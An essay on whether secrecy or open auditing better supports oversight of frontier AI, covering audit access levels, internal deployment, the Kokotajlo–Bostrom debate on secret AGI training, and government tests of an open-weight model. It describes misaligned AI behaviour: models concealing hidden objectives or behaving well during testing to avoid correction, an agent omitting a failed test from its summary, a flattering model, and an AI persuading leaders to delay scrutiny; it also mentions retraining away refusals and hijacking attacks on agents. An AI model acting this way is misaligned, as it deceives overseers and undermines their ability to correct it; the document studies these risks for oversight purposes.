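# Secrecy or open auditing: which better supports oversight of advanced AI development

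## What a developer can keep secret, and who can be allowed to look

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They sell access to many of these models and publish some documents about them. Most of what they know stays inside the company, including the trained models, the training methods, the logs of what the models do, and managers' reasons for allowing one use and refusing another. Oversight of AI development means that people other than those managers can find out what is happening and act on it. People disagree about how to arrange this. Some want developers to publish far more. Others favor audits, in which people who did not do the work check a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria, often on condition that they keep much of what they see confidential.

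### One unreleased model, four people asking

Well before a model goes on sale, someone has to decide whether its developer can safely use it for in-house work such as coding and research. This is usually called internal deployment, whether or not the public can also use the model. It can carry more risk than public use. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often run internal models with fewer safeguards and give them permissions that no customer's chatbot has, such as reading proprietary code or launching training runs. A model with a hidden fault could then spoil the training of its successor.

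Members of the public cannot try a model that a developer uses only internally. They can only read what the developer chooses to publish, which is sometimes a good deal. Anthropic published a system card (a summary of a model's tests and safeguards) and a separate risk report for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was already using internally. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), these documents disclosed that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test the model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its makers intend) before staff used it widely, but readers cannot check whether 24 hours was enough.

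An outside evaluator, an organisation independent of the developer that tests its models or reviews its practices, may see much more if the developer agrees. METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its staff had access to the most capable internal models at all four companies and to non-public information about how the companies used them.

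SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to send state regulators quarterly summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Kwon and Casper note that these summaries come without the underlying test data and that the law contains no mechanism for independent verification. Regulators therefore cannot redo the analysis behind a developer's conclusions. They also cannot easily tell whether the developer has a model that the summary leaves out.

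Unlike all of these people, a member of the company's own board gives the company little reason to worry about leaks to competitors, and the board may be able to stop the deployment. But she learns mostly what executives show her, and she may lack the expertise to interpret a test result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that boards and executives receive the full text of any audit, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version.

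### The things that can be open or closed

The four people would have had different results if they had asked for something else. A developer holds at least seven kinds of material relevant to safety and can treat each one separately.

| Material | What it holds | What an outsider could check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training sets and that make up the model | What the model can do once its safeguards are off |
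| Algorithmic secrets | Unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models more capable | How quickly stronger models may follow |
| Training data and records | The material the model learned from, and logs of how training scored it | Where a bad habit came from |
| Test results | Scores, methods and failures from the developer's own evaluations | Whether the published conclusion follows from the tests |
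| Agents' activity records | Commands, messages, file changes and written reasoning | What the models did during unsupervised work |
| Incidents | Accidents, thefts, break-ins, attempts to get round controls | Whether safeguards failed in practice, and how often |
| Decisions and their reasons | Who approved a use, on what evidence, over whose objections | Whether the company kept to its own rules |

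A model has open weights when anyone can download and run its trained parameters. Releasing the weights does not by itself disclose anything in the table's other rows. The written reasoning in agents' records is called the chain of thought, which a model writes before its answer. Decisions may rest on a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A company can publish the argument and withhold the evidence.

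Each row also allows for degrees of disclosure. Charnock and colleagues would like developers to report what proportion of changes to their training pipeline a human expert reviews. A competitor would learn little from this figure about how the pipeline works, but if it were low, everyone else would learn that models are altering the training of other models without much supervision. For the same reason, the paper allows that such data may fit better in a private report to regulators. For information about how an internal model relates to those on sale, it suggests telling auditors and regulators at once and the public after a short delay.

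So "open" and "closed" are shorthand for many separate choices. Bostrom, a philosopher, made the general point in 2017 when he described openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions" in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. With seven kinds of material and four audiences (everyone, chosen evaluators, government and the board), a developer has 28 decisions to make about access. It must also decide whether to share a summary or the full document, and when to share it.

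A confidential audit is one such combination, open to one party and closed to the rest. In early 2026 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) records in its review of the report that Anthropic gave it the full text, with nothing removed. In a second review, METR examined what Anthropic had written about the risks of automating its own research. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the extra material METR had: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Someone with only the public version could use none of this material and had to rely on METR's conclusions.

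METR wrote in its published verdict (2026) that, on the evidence in Anthropic's original report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the company's conclusion that the catastrophic risk was very low. Later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model was incapable of research in key domains. The public therefore learned that the conclusion had been weakly supported when Anthropic first published it, which most readers would not have learned from the report alone.

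How far to trust such a verdict depends partly on the contract behind it, which outsiders rarely see. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. METR addressed this in the *Frontier Risk Report* by stating that, except where the text noted otherwise, the companies' redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still cannot see the missing passages, but they have the word of someone who has. For any such arrangement, it helps to ask who had access, what they could see, who decided what to publish, and what changed as a result.

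### How deep the access goes

Two auditors who both have "access to the model" may be able to find quite different things. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) classifies the kinds of access, taking the terms black-box and white-box from software testing and adding a new one, outside-the-box.

Black-box access lets an auditor only send a model inputs and see its outputs. This is already better than relying on documents, since a developer may write that a model refuses to help with a certain crime, and an auditor who can type a request may discover that it helps. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the weakest form of access to a trained model and the least that an informative audit needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the system being audited. However, an auditor can try only a tiny fraction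 of the possible inputs, and a run of good answers does not establish that the next one will be good.

White-box access lets the auditor inspect and modify the model's weights and its internal activations, the values it computes as it runs. A dormant ability is the clearest example of a fault that only this access reliably reveals. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the knowledge behind the refusal can survive. Casper and colleagues report research showing that further training on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo the safety measures in large language models. An auditor who can retrain a copy can therefore see what a thief could do by retraining stolen weights, while an auditor with black-box access sees a model that refuses. Grey-box access covers the many levels between black-box and white-box, in which the auditor gets some of the internal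 information, such as the probability the model gave to each word.

Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: training data, code, documents, logs and staff. It is separate from access to the weights, since even complete control of a model does not give an auditor a list of what it was trained on. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that earlier checks had missed.

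Training records can also reveal mistakes in the training process. Anthropic disclosed in its risk report on Claude Mythos that a technical error had exposed about 8% of the model's chains of thought to the reward function, the part of training that scores a model's behaviour. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* adds that the same error affected two other models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. A model scored on its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks good, so that people who monitor the reasoning learn less from it. Talking to the finished model would probably not have revealed the error, because the evidence was in the training set-up.

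One experiment comes close to testing these differences. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers taught a model that the AI system scoring its answers had 52 odd preferences, such as chocolate in any recipe. They trained the model to cater to such preferences and to conceal why. Four other teams, who knew none of this, then tried to work out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded. The fourth, which had no access to the training data, failed. According to VentureBeat, that team had no access to the weights either, only to the model's inputs and outputs.

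Anthropic credits the training data with the difference. The comparison cannot really show this, because the losing team lacked both kinds of deeper access, and Anthropic itself advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. A real fault may not trace back to one small set of documents that an auditor can find. Another example is perhaps more instructive, because a white-box method found a cause that a search of the training data had missed. The model had written a recipe for a chocolate omelette, and when the researchers searched the data for similar text, they found recipes. When they looked at the model's internal activity as it wrote the recipe, they found features (internal patterns that stand for a concept) connected with the scoring system's biases. By switching these features on and off, they showed that the features caused the model to add chocolate.

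Deeper access raises concerns about leaks. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run their tests through an interface that never releases the weights, or having them work in a secure room at the company. The second idea resembles an embedded evaluator, an outside evaluator whose staff work on the developer's premises or systems. These staff may have employee-level access, meaning access to internal tools, documents and people comparable to that of an employee doing similar work. This can include all the kinds of access above, but it doesn't have to, because many employees never work with the weights.

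### When many agents work together

The discussion so far has covered one model and one auditor. Developers also run multi-agent systems, in which many AI agents work at once and can exchange messages or files. An agent here is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

More agents produce more logs, and their interactions are also hard to audit. Suppose one agent runs a test, the test fails, and the agent leaves the failure out of its summary. A second agent reads the summary and approves the code. The second agent's log shows no error, so the auditor can find the problem only by comparing the two logs. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs and a thousand form 499,500, so nobody can read all the exchanges as they might read a single transcript. Kwon and Casper argue that such systems can behave in ways that no agent would on its own,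 and that where one system can call on others, rewrite their code and start training runs, no single checkpoint captures the combined risk. Brundage and colleagues similarly expect the final output to become less informative, because it reveals little about how the interacting models arrived at it. An auditor of a multi-agent system therefore needs the messages, the shared files and a record of which agent had permission to do what.

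### Reasons for secrecy and for openness

Developers have three usual reasons for keeping material closed. The most direct is to prevent theft and misuse. Someone who steals the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. A description of how a company monitors its agents might help an intruder avoid the monitors. Charnock and colleagues note that it might also help a misaligned model, since models can read published documents.

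Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. The share of computing power that a company gives to its internal models can reveal its research strategy, and rivals can learn of a large training run long before the product is released. Bostrom summarises a broader argument from economists that firms invest less in ideas they cannot keep to themselves for a while.

The remaining reason is to protect candour inside the firm. Staff may hesitate to write down a doubt if they expect it to become public. Charnock and colleagues say pressure to publish might also discourage companies from examining their own practices too closely, because they would have to disclose whatever they found.

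Outsiders, however, can find errors. OpenAI's tests failed to catch that an update made its model GPT-4o flatter users. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* suggests outside experts might have spotted the problem. British and American government testers have found ways around Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, which the companies then strengthened. Those testers worked with non-public versions of the safeguards, so their success supports giving some outsiders access more than it supports giving access to everyone.

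Openness may also deter the few people who control a very capable internal model from using it for their own ends, because they have more to fear if others know who has access and which uses the company forbids. Deterrence also needs some penalty for false statements. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposes making it illegal for a developer to lie about whether it complies with its own safety framework, so that existing whistleblower protections would cover an employee who reports the lie.

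Finally, the public and its representatives need information to make decisions about AI. Transformer argues that if a company discovers its model can explain new routes to a biological weapon, biosecurity experts and officials have to hear of it at once so they can prepare. Anthropic makes a milder case that published safety frameworks and system cards would help policymakers judge whether further regulation is warranted. It would require companies to publish the system card "at deployment", with redactions where publication would endanger safety. If deployment means release to customers, the company could already be using the model to work on its own code before outsiders can read the card.

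## The argument over training the most capable AI in secret

A short delay between a model's first internal use and the publication of its system card may do little harm. The delay matters more if the internal model is far ahead of anything on sale, and most if that model can do much of the research needed to build its successor. A developer could then build several generations of AI before the public saw the first. People were arguing about whether secrecy would make such development safer long before any company was capable of it, and at least one of them has since changed sides.

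### Few people would know

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, argued against secrecy in a 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He thinks there is a good chance that somebody will train one before the end of the decade, and that hardly anyone will know for some months. He guesses, without giving data, that the public typically hears of a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists.

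Kokotajlo expects the leaders of an AGI project to prolong the delay while they use the system to automate their own research. He thinks they would fear a public backlash and competitors racing harder to catch up, and might privately fear being shut down. He compares them to the leaders of the Manhattan Project, who hid the project from Congress partly because they thought Congress might cut off its funding.

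If that is right, a few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether the system was safe. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which worries to dismiss. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, staff might propose retraining the system so that people could monitor its high-level thoughts. This would take a lot of time and money and produce a weaker system, and they couldn't be sure that the method worked. In a secret project, everyone with a say in whether to accept the proposal would already be part of the project.

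Having only a few people look for faults is more worrying because faults in AI systems don't always show. Kokotajlo distinguishes faults that lead a system to stop people from noticing and fixing them from all other faults. If a system has picked up goals its makers never intended and understands that they would correct it, it has a reason to behave well during testing. He argues that a single fault of this sort could be catastrophic once the system is more capable than its overseers and has wide permissions. He therefore wants many more people looking for such faults, and estimates that openness would provide 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower.

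That wide range shows how rough the estimate is. Extra reviewers also help only with faults that people know how to find, and Kokotajlo himself writes that the tools for reading a network's internal workings are at an early stage. A thousand researchers with a bad tool may do no better than thirty, although some of them might build a better one if they had access to the latest models. His essay also gives odds for each type of misalignment, but they are hard to use because he assigns 35% to a "Type 0" and 15% to a "Type 6", neither of which is on his list of types.

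His argument about power applies even if the system does exactly what its makers want. The few people who control it could tell it to help them take over the government, or do something less drastic but still bad. For instance, they might fear that if they gave up power they would be tried for earlier reckless decisions, and ask their AI how to avoid that.

Kokotajlo argues that telling the White House would not solve the problem, because even project leaders with bad intentions would want to do so. A president who first hears of the project from a whistleblower may shut it down, but one who has been involved from the start is likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. The president would also lack the expertise to judge the safety case, and each outside expert consulted would be another possible leak. The government's knowledge of the project would therefore be poor evidence that anyone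 independent had checked the safety case.

This is a long chain of predictions, and Kokotajlo says he is not confident in it. He says an early prediction could be wrong if, for example, training an AGI turned out to require learning from millions of conversations with customers, because nobody could do that in secret.

### Why Kokotajlo once preferred secrecy

Kokotajlo used to think openness was bad for humanity because he expected it to set off an intense race, won by somebody who cut corners on safety or used AGI aggressively to seize power. He now thinks the race is happening anyway and that rivals will go about as fast as they can whether or not the leader announces its milestones. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies are doing. Soviet spies learned about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress. On this view, secrecy hides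 AI development more effectively from most of the voters and legislators who might object than from foreign governments with spies.

He had also thought of openness as a single scale, with published weights and code at one end, and had hoped to guard against a power grab by making sure good people got to AGI first. He now expects the situation to be chaotic enough to tempt good people too.

His proposals are for something in between. Chief executives would state publicly that training AGI in secret is unsafe and unethical, and promise not to do it. Once a company's systems reached agreed benchmark scores, it would publish its best internal results. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the company was still using internally. The company would publish its safety case, keep it up to date, and let employees criticise it in public without clearing their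 words first. The weights would stay closed. (The AI 2040 plan, which has its own section below, would have developers publish nearly all their research.)

Under this arrangement, thousands of people could examine the system's behaviour and the argument for its safety, and the company would not control what they said. Kokotajlo concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions, so he is counting on the others to object in time and on the group to listen.

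### What a lead can buy

The best argument for secrecy is that it could give the leading developer more time to make its AI safe. Bostrom divides the long-term danger into a control problem, which is how to get an AI to do what its designers intend, and a political problem, which is how to get the people it empowers to use it for the common good. He argues that openness about science and code makes the control problem harder because it narrows the gaps between competitors. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the lead.

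A leading developer with competitors close behind cannot pause without losing its lead. Some safety work may be impossible until the rest of the system exists, and Bostrom supposes that this work takes six months. A developer 12 months ahead of its nearest rival could pause for those six months and still be six months ahead. But if it had published its algorithms, and the rival had used them to cut the gap to three months, the same pause would leave the developer three months behind. It could go ahead with half the safety work done, or it could finish the work and hope that the rival, now in front, was equally careful.

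The result changes if publication also brings help, as these invented figures show.

| What the developer does | Lead (months) | Safety work needed (months) | Lead left after the work (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything secret | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Publishes its algorithms | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| Publishes its algorithms, and outsiders do half the safety work | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Publishes only its safety methods, and outsiders help | 11 | 4 | 7 |

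This developer loses nine months of its lead if it publishes its algorithms. Outside help can save it at most six months of safety work, which cannot fully make up for the loss. Publishing safety methods can leave the developer better off than secrecy does if rivals learn little else from them.

Bostrom adds that safety may also reduce performance. If a safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead can accept the slowdown for a while. The risk also grows with the number of competitors, because it takes only one to go ahead without adequate safeguards. If each had an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 19% with two competitors and 65% with ten.

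This shows what a careful developer could do with a lead, but not that a developer would do it. If the secret developer in the example wrongly believes that one month of safety work is enough, it will spend only one month of its 12-month lead on safety. A developer with a three-month lead might spend all three months on safety if outside critics had persuaded it that six were needed. The argument therefore depends partly on whether time or knowledge is scarcer, and Bostrom gives a reason to worry about knowledge. He suggests that it is easier to fool oneself about whether an AI is safe than about whether it is capable, because capability gets more objective feedback. In a footnote to the 2016 version of his paper, he also remarks that most groups will consider themselves exceptionally altruistic and safety-oriented whether or not they are.

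The effect on the political problem is less clear. Openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of AI, but it may also help a very small group to win, which could be good or bad depending on the group. Bostrom illustrates this with a toy model, which he calls too simple to be realistic. Building an AI requires *k* ideas, and each researcher finds any one of them at a rate of *r* a year. In *y* years, a lone researcher finds a particular idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and a team of *n* finds it with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*nry*). The team is therefore (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely as the lone researcher to find all *k* ideas. With *r* = 0.1, ten researchers, one year and three ideas, the team is about 290 times as likely to succeed. If two of the three ideas are already public, it is less than seven times as likely.

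### Where the two of them disagree

Although Bostrom is often cited for the case against openness, he recommends partial openness, enough for outsiders to contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals. He does not defend the kind of secrecy that Kokotajlo attacks, so their views are closer than one might expect.

| What a developer could publish | Bostrom | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
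| Algorithms and code | Good in the near term; risky near the end, because it tightens the race | Not among his proposals |
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Good, if little else leaks with them | Publish the safety case and invite criticism |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed: society can prepare, but the race may get worse | Publish the best internal scores above a set level |
| Goals and governance | Generally good, since it may build trust | Let the public watch and criticise the hard decisions |

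Bostrom and Kokotajlo differ mainly over transparency about capabilities. Bostrom cites a simple model of an AI race in which more transparency makes things worse on average, even when it reveals nothing that would help anyone design an AI. This is plausible, since a team that discovers it is barely behind has a new reason to skimp on safety. If Kokotajlo is right that all developers are already racing as fast as they can, the discovery changes little. Neither has measured how hard developers would race with and without such disclosures.

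Bostrom also considers whether a project could start open, while the stakes are low, and close later. It would get the early benefits of openness and keep its lead for the dangerous stage. But nobody could then treat its early openness as a promise to share what it eventually built.

### Whether secrecy rots an organisation

Bostrom's argument assumes that a secretive developer stays competent enough to use its lead well. Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineering professor who had chaired a research laboratory, doubted that secretive organisations stay competent for long. In an essay about military technology in peacetime, Kantrowitz (1989) distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" ones, which powerful people protect for prestige, politics or money. Critics in open science attack cherished errors at meetings and in journals, but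 in a secret project the dispute becomes a political fight, usually in scientific language, and the stronger side wins. Staff also notice colleagues using secrecy to get ahead without suffering for it, so the habit spreads and the rules against it become harder to enforce.

It is unclear how much of this applies to companies. Many firms develop products in secret and do well, probably in part because they eventually have to sell them. Kantrowitz allowed for this when he limited his suspicion to operations that escape both public scrutiny and "free marketplace control". A customer who gets bad code from a chatbot can switch to another. But a model that a developer keeps for its own research has no customers, so the market cannot correct the developer's mistakes about it, at least until they show up in a later product.

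Kantrowitz's argument fits the timescale even less well. He thought corruption took time to spread, and he used this to explain why secrecy had worked in the Second World War, when new organisations recruited people who had not yet learned to abuse it. Kokotajlo's scenario lasts months. A developer that began working in secret tomorrow would be more like one of those wartime organisations than an old defence agency, and by Kantrowitz's reasoning it might do well for a while. But the point about cherished errors would apply from the first day, because an executive who has told investors that a system is safe already has a motive to defend that claim.

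Kantrowitz gives few cases as evidence of the decay he describes. The most interesting involves the National Security Agency, the American codebreaking service, whose former director had objected to open academic work on cryptography, arguing that it might show other countries that their codes were weak. Kantrowitz replied that if a handful of mathematicians could find what other countries' secret programmes had missed, they could presumably also find what the NSA had missed. He concluded that governments should fund open research alongside their secret projects, without giving the open researchers access to the secrets. Applied to AI, his argument would support independent research on safety methods. Such research would be less useful for finding a fault in a particular model, since researchers cannot test a model they do not have.

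### The exchange of 2016

Many of these arguments came up in a short exchange in 2016. Bill Hibbard, Ben Goertzel and others had published an article and a petition in favour of transparent, open-source AI. The blog post "Should AI Be Open?" objected that open source would teach malicious or careless people to build dangerous systems. It contrasted a "Dr. Good", who might develop AI responsibly, with a "Dr. Evil" and a "Dr. Amoral".

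Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, asked how anyone would know that Dr. Good was good. He noted that trade secrecy had allowed Volkswagen to misrepresent what its emissions software did. He expected the first human-level systems to need so much computing power that only a few institutions could build them, and thought this would let governments detect and stop secret projects. Frontier training has remained expensive, but officials cannot tell from a data centre's location whether it is serving customers or training a new model.

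Goertzel, in *Transparent AGI* (2016), thought the case for secrecy depended on what AGI turned out to require. If it required only one simple trick, there would be a reasonable argument for keeping the trick secret, assuming one trusted the people who knew it. If it required years of work on many separate components, the secret would leak anyway as staff changed jobs, and a large and varied community would probably build something more robust than a closed group would. He favored openness but said neither side had a decisive argument.

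A few months later Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, suggested a compromise. A developer could publish the code for the objective a system is trained to pursue and withhold the code that does the optimising. People could then check whether the aim was acceptable without being able to build the system. This would help against a developer with bad aims, but it would not reveal the faults that worry Kokotajlo most, where the system ends up with goals that differ from the written ones.

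### Models that only the staff can use

In 2016, leading AI companies still published much of their research, so a large hidden lead was mostly hypothetical. Internal deployment makes it a practical concern. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) starts from the premise that companies will deploy the most advanced future systems internally first, and it calls the governance of highly advanced systems inside the companies that develop them a "critical blind spot". METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) attributes this blind spot to many companies' safety policies, which concentrate on testing before public release. Testing at that point is sensible when the main risk is to the customer, but it is too late if the developer's own staff have already been using the model for months.

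Outsiders cannot easily measure how far internal models are ahead of released ones, but AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) gives one example. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that performed at gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition and that it did not intend to release for months. This shows a gap in mathematics, though not necessarily in other areas, and one example is little evidence of whether the gap is growing.

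It might plausibly grow because a company whose model speeds up AI research may not want to sell that model to customers who include its competitors. AI Frontiers expects this motive to strengthen as models improve, which would make the most useful research models the ones outsiders are least likely to see. Companies also have a financial reason to release models, since a frontier training run cost close to $1 billion in 2025 and investors like to see products. But a company might satisfy investors by selling a weaker model and keeping the better one.

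The same article gives some evidence of how much AI research AI now does. It reports that Google generated more than a quarter of its new code with AI and gave its engineers an internal-only assistant trained on proprietary data. It also cites METR's estimates that GPT-5 had about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person around two hours, and that the length of tasks models could complete at that rate was doubling roughly every seven months. These figures are from August 2025, and newer models can do considerably more. They also measure only software work, which is narrower than research. An engineer who accepts a hundred lines of AI-written code may still have decided which experiment to run and what its result meant. For oversight, it would be more useful to know how many of those decisions people still make, which neither figure measures.

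Internal models can still be stolen, and a thief who wants frontier capabilities needs the internal model because the public one is months old. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how its researchers design models. In July 2025 an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. RAND researchers have defined five security levels for frontier AI, and the fifth is meant to withstand the world's most capable attackers. According to AI Frontiers, Google said its Gemini 2.5 was aligned with the second. This evidence lends some support to Kokotajlo's claim that foreign spies will find out what the public does not.

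### Does more AI labour mean fewer witnesses?

Big secret projects have usually needed a lot of people, which makes leaks more likely. Kokotajlo mentions two that leaked at Google, Dragonfly (a censored search engine for China) and Maven (image analysis for the Pentagon). He expects an AGI project to involve fewer humans, because AI would do more of the research.

A rising share of AI labour is very weak evidence of how many people could blow the whistle. A company might have 1,000 researchers and an AI that writes four-fifths of their code. If the researchers all use the latest internal model, they all know what it can do, and the company has as many witnesses as before. It might even hire more people, because each is now more productive.

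AI labour makes it practical for a small group to develop AI in secret. Thirty people cannot ordinarily do the work of a thousand, but they could if AI agents did most of it. Managers could then restrict the best model to those thirty without slowing down much. Whether they would do so depends on how the company divides up access. Outsiders who want early warning should therefore ask how many employees can use the most capable model, and whether that number is falling, rather than rely on the share of code that AI writes.

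The agents would also leave logs, which in principle are better evidence than an employee's testimony because they don't depend on memory. But the company decides who reads the logs, and may decide how long to keep them. Kokotajlo expects security teams to want AI to monitor the network and identify employees who might be leaking, which would make it harder for any remaining human witness to come forward. He also asks, without answering, whether an AI should report its owners' wrongdoing to the public or the government.

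A witness also has to be believed. One participant in the discussion below *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* thought that people in the industry and their investors would know roughly what was going on anyway, while the public could dismiss it as hype unless a more credible source confirmed it. Another doubted there would be much to hide, since anyone can guess what a developer nine months ahead is working on, such as longer tasks, better memory and fewer errors. Such a guess might well be right, but it wouldn't help anyone find out whether a particular system was hiding something from its testers.

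### Objections to disclosure, and some replies

The same discussion contains a sharper version of Bostrom's worry, which is that Kokotajlo's measures could help competitors a great deal even though the weights and code would stay closed. Published scores would show rivals which research directions work and help them raise money, and access to a model would let them train cheaper copies on its outputs. American companies probably spy on one another less effectively than the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so even if the Chinese government already knows what a company is doing, its American competitors may not.

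The reply was to consider a rule that binds every company, and ask whether developers really spend more on safety when their domestic rivals are further behind. The objector answered that a common rule might still favour the wrong companies, because the firms that spend heavily on guarding their secrets would lose the most from disclosure and may also be the ones that spend heavily on safety. He still thought more transparency would probably raise safety spending overall, and guessed that there was a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would lower it.

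The risk of misuse is an easier objection to address. Companies have been reluctant to give even academics models without the usual refusals, and this proposal would require trusting 10,000 researchers with them. The proposed safeguards were to monitor the researchers, limit how much each could use a model, and have humans read about 0.1% of the transcripts with help from AI. If each researcher held 1,000 conversations, reviewers would have 10,000 transcripts to read, which a modest team could manage. It is harder to tell from a transcript whether somebody asking about weapons is testing the model or planning an attack. Vetting the researchers beforehand would help, but it would also let somebody choose who gets to criticize the models.

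The objection about power is harder to answer. One commenter argued that whoever decides the system's goals will hold the power, whether or not the public is watching. There is no reliable way to combine the wishes of a whole population into instructions for an AI. If a developer went public and tried to set up a democratic process, either the government would take it over or the result would be more or less random. Kokotajlo's proposals do not solve this, and he doesn't claim that they do. At most they make it harder for a small group to seize power unnoticed, because other people would know enough to resist while they still could. This is a smaller benefit than a fair distribution of power, but it may matter most in an emergency.

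Another commenter pointed out a weakness in Kokotajlo's idea of getting promises from chief executives. An AI system that was hiding its faults would prefer that few people examined it. It would also be advising the leaders who had promised to let others in, and could give them good reasons to wait another month. Because a voluntary promise is easy to postpone in this way, there is an argument for making disclosure a legal duty, which the developer cannot waive.

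## Open-weight models: what anyone can check, and what stays hidden

A developer can delay or withdraw promised access to a model, but it cannot take back weights it has already published. In China, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai publish the weights of leading models. In the United States, IBM does the same, and Meta does so for some models. Outsiders have examined these models without needing permission, so these models are a good test of how much openness helps.

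### What a downloaded copy allows

A model used through a company's interface runs on the company's computers, so the company can put a filter in front of it, replace it overnight, keep a copy of the questions or close the user's account. The company can do none of this when a tester runs the model on her own machines. She can record the model's internal activations while it answers, as researchers did to trace the chocolate in the omelette recipe to its cause. She can retrain a copy to see how easily its refusals can be removed. If somebody disputes her result a year later, both of them can repeat the test on the same model. She can also publish her findings, since she has usually not signed an agreement that gives the developer a say.

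The tester can also keep her questions secret by running them on a downloaded copy of the model. Questions sent through a developer's interface reach the developer's servers and could then end up in the training data for its next model.

Even the small files that come with a model's weights can reveal what it was built on. Rakuten AI 3.0 launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, with funding from a government programme for national AI. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, an inspection of its configuration files showed that it was built on DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model.

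### Two governments test the same model

Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. Three weeks later the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers without querying Z.ai's. They reproduced two of the scores that Z.ai had reported to check that they had set the model up properly. This work required data-centre chips, so only people with a fair amount of money could do the same.

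Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI tested coding partly with PortBench, its own unpublished set of tasks in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability, its safeguards, and its resistance to attacks when it works as an agent. Z.ai had reported no benchmark results on any of these. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working exploit with no openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. When it worked as an agent, none of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI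 tried succeeded against it.

CAISI could do all of this without Z.ai's cooperation. For the American models in the comparison, it used versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off. The public can't get these versions, so CAISI presumably needed the developers' help.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested GLM-5.2 on different tasks, also without going through Z.ai. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short hacking tasks, the easiest suited to a data analyst and the hardest usually requiring a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 had five attempts at each and did about as well as Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty. CAISI had also put the model's hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6. In a longer exercise, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, GLM-5.2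 got only as far as Opus 4.5.

A second opinion is valuable because an American agency has an interest in how Chinese models score. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* makes this point about CAISI's earlier tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI had reported a widening gap between the two countries, while an independent index showed a steady gap. Nobody outside CAISI can rerun PortBench, but anyone who distrusts the result can test the same weights with other questions. The British and American institutes work together, so their findings are less independent than they look. A similar result from a Chinese university would be more persuasive.

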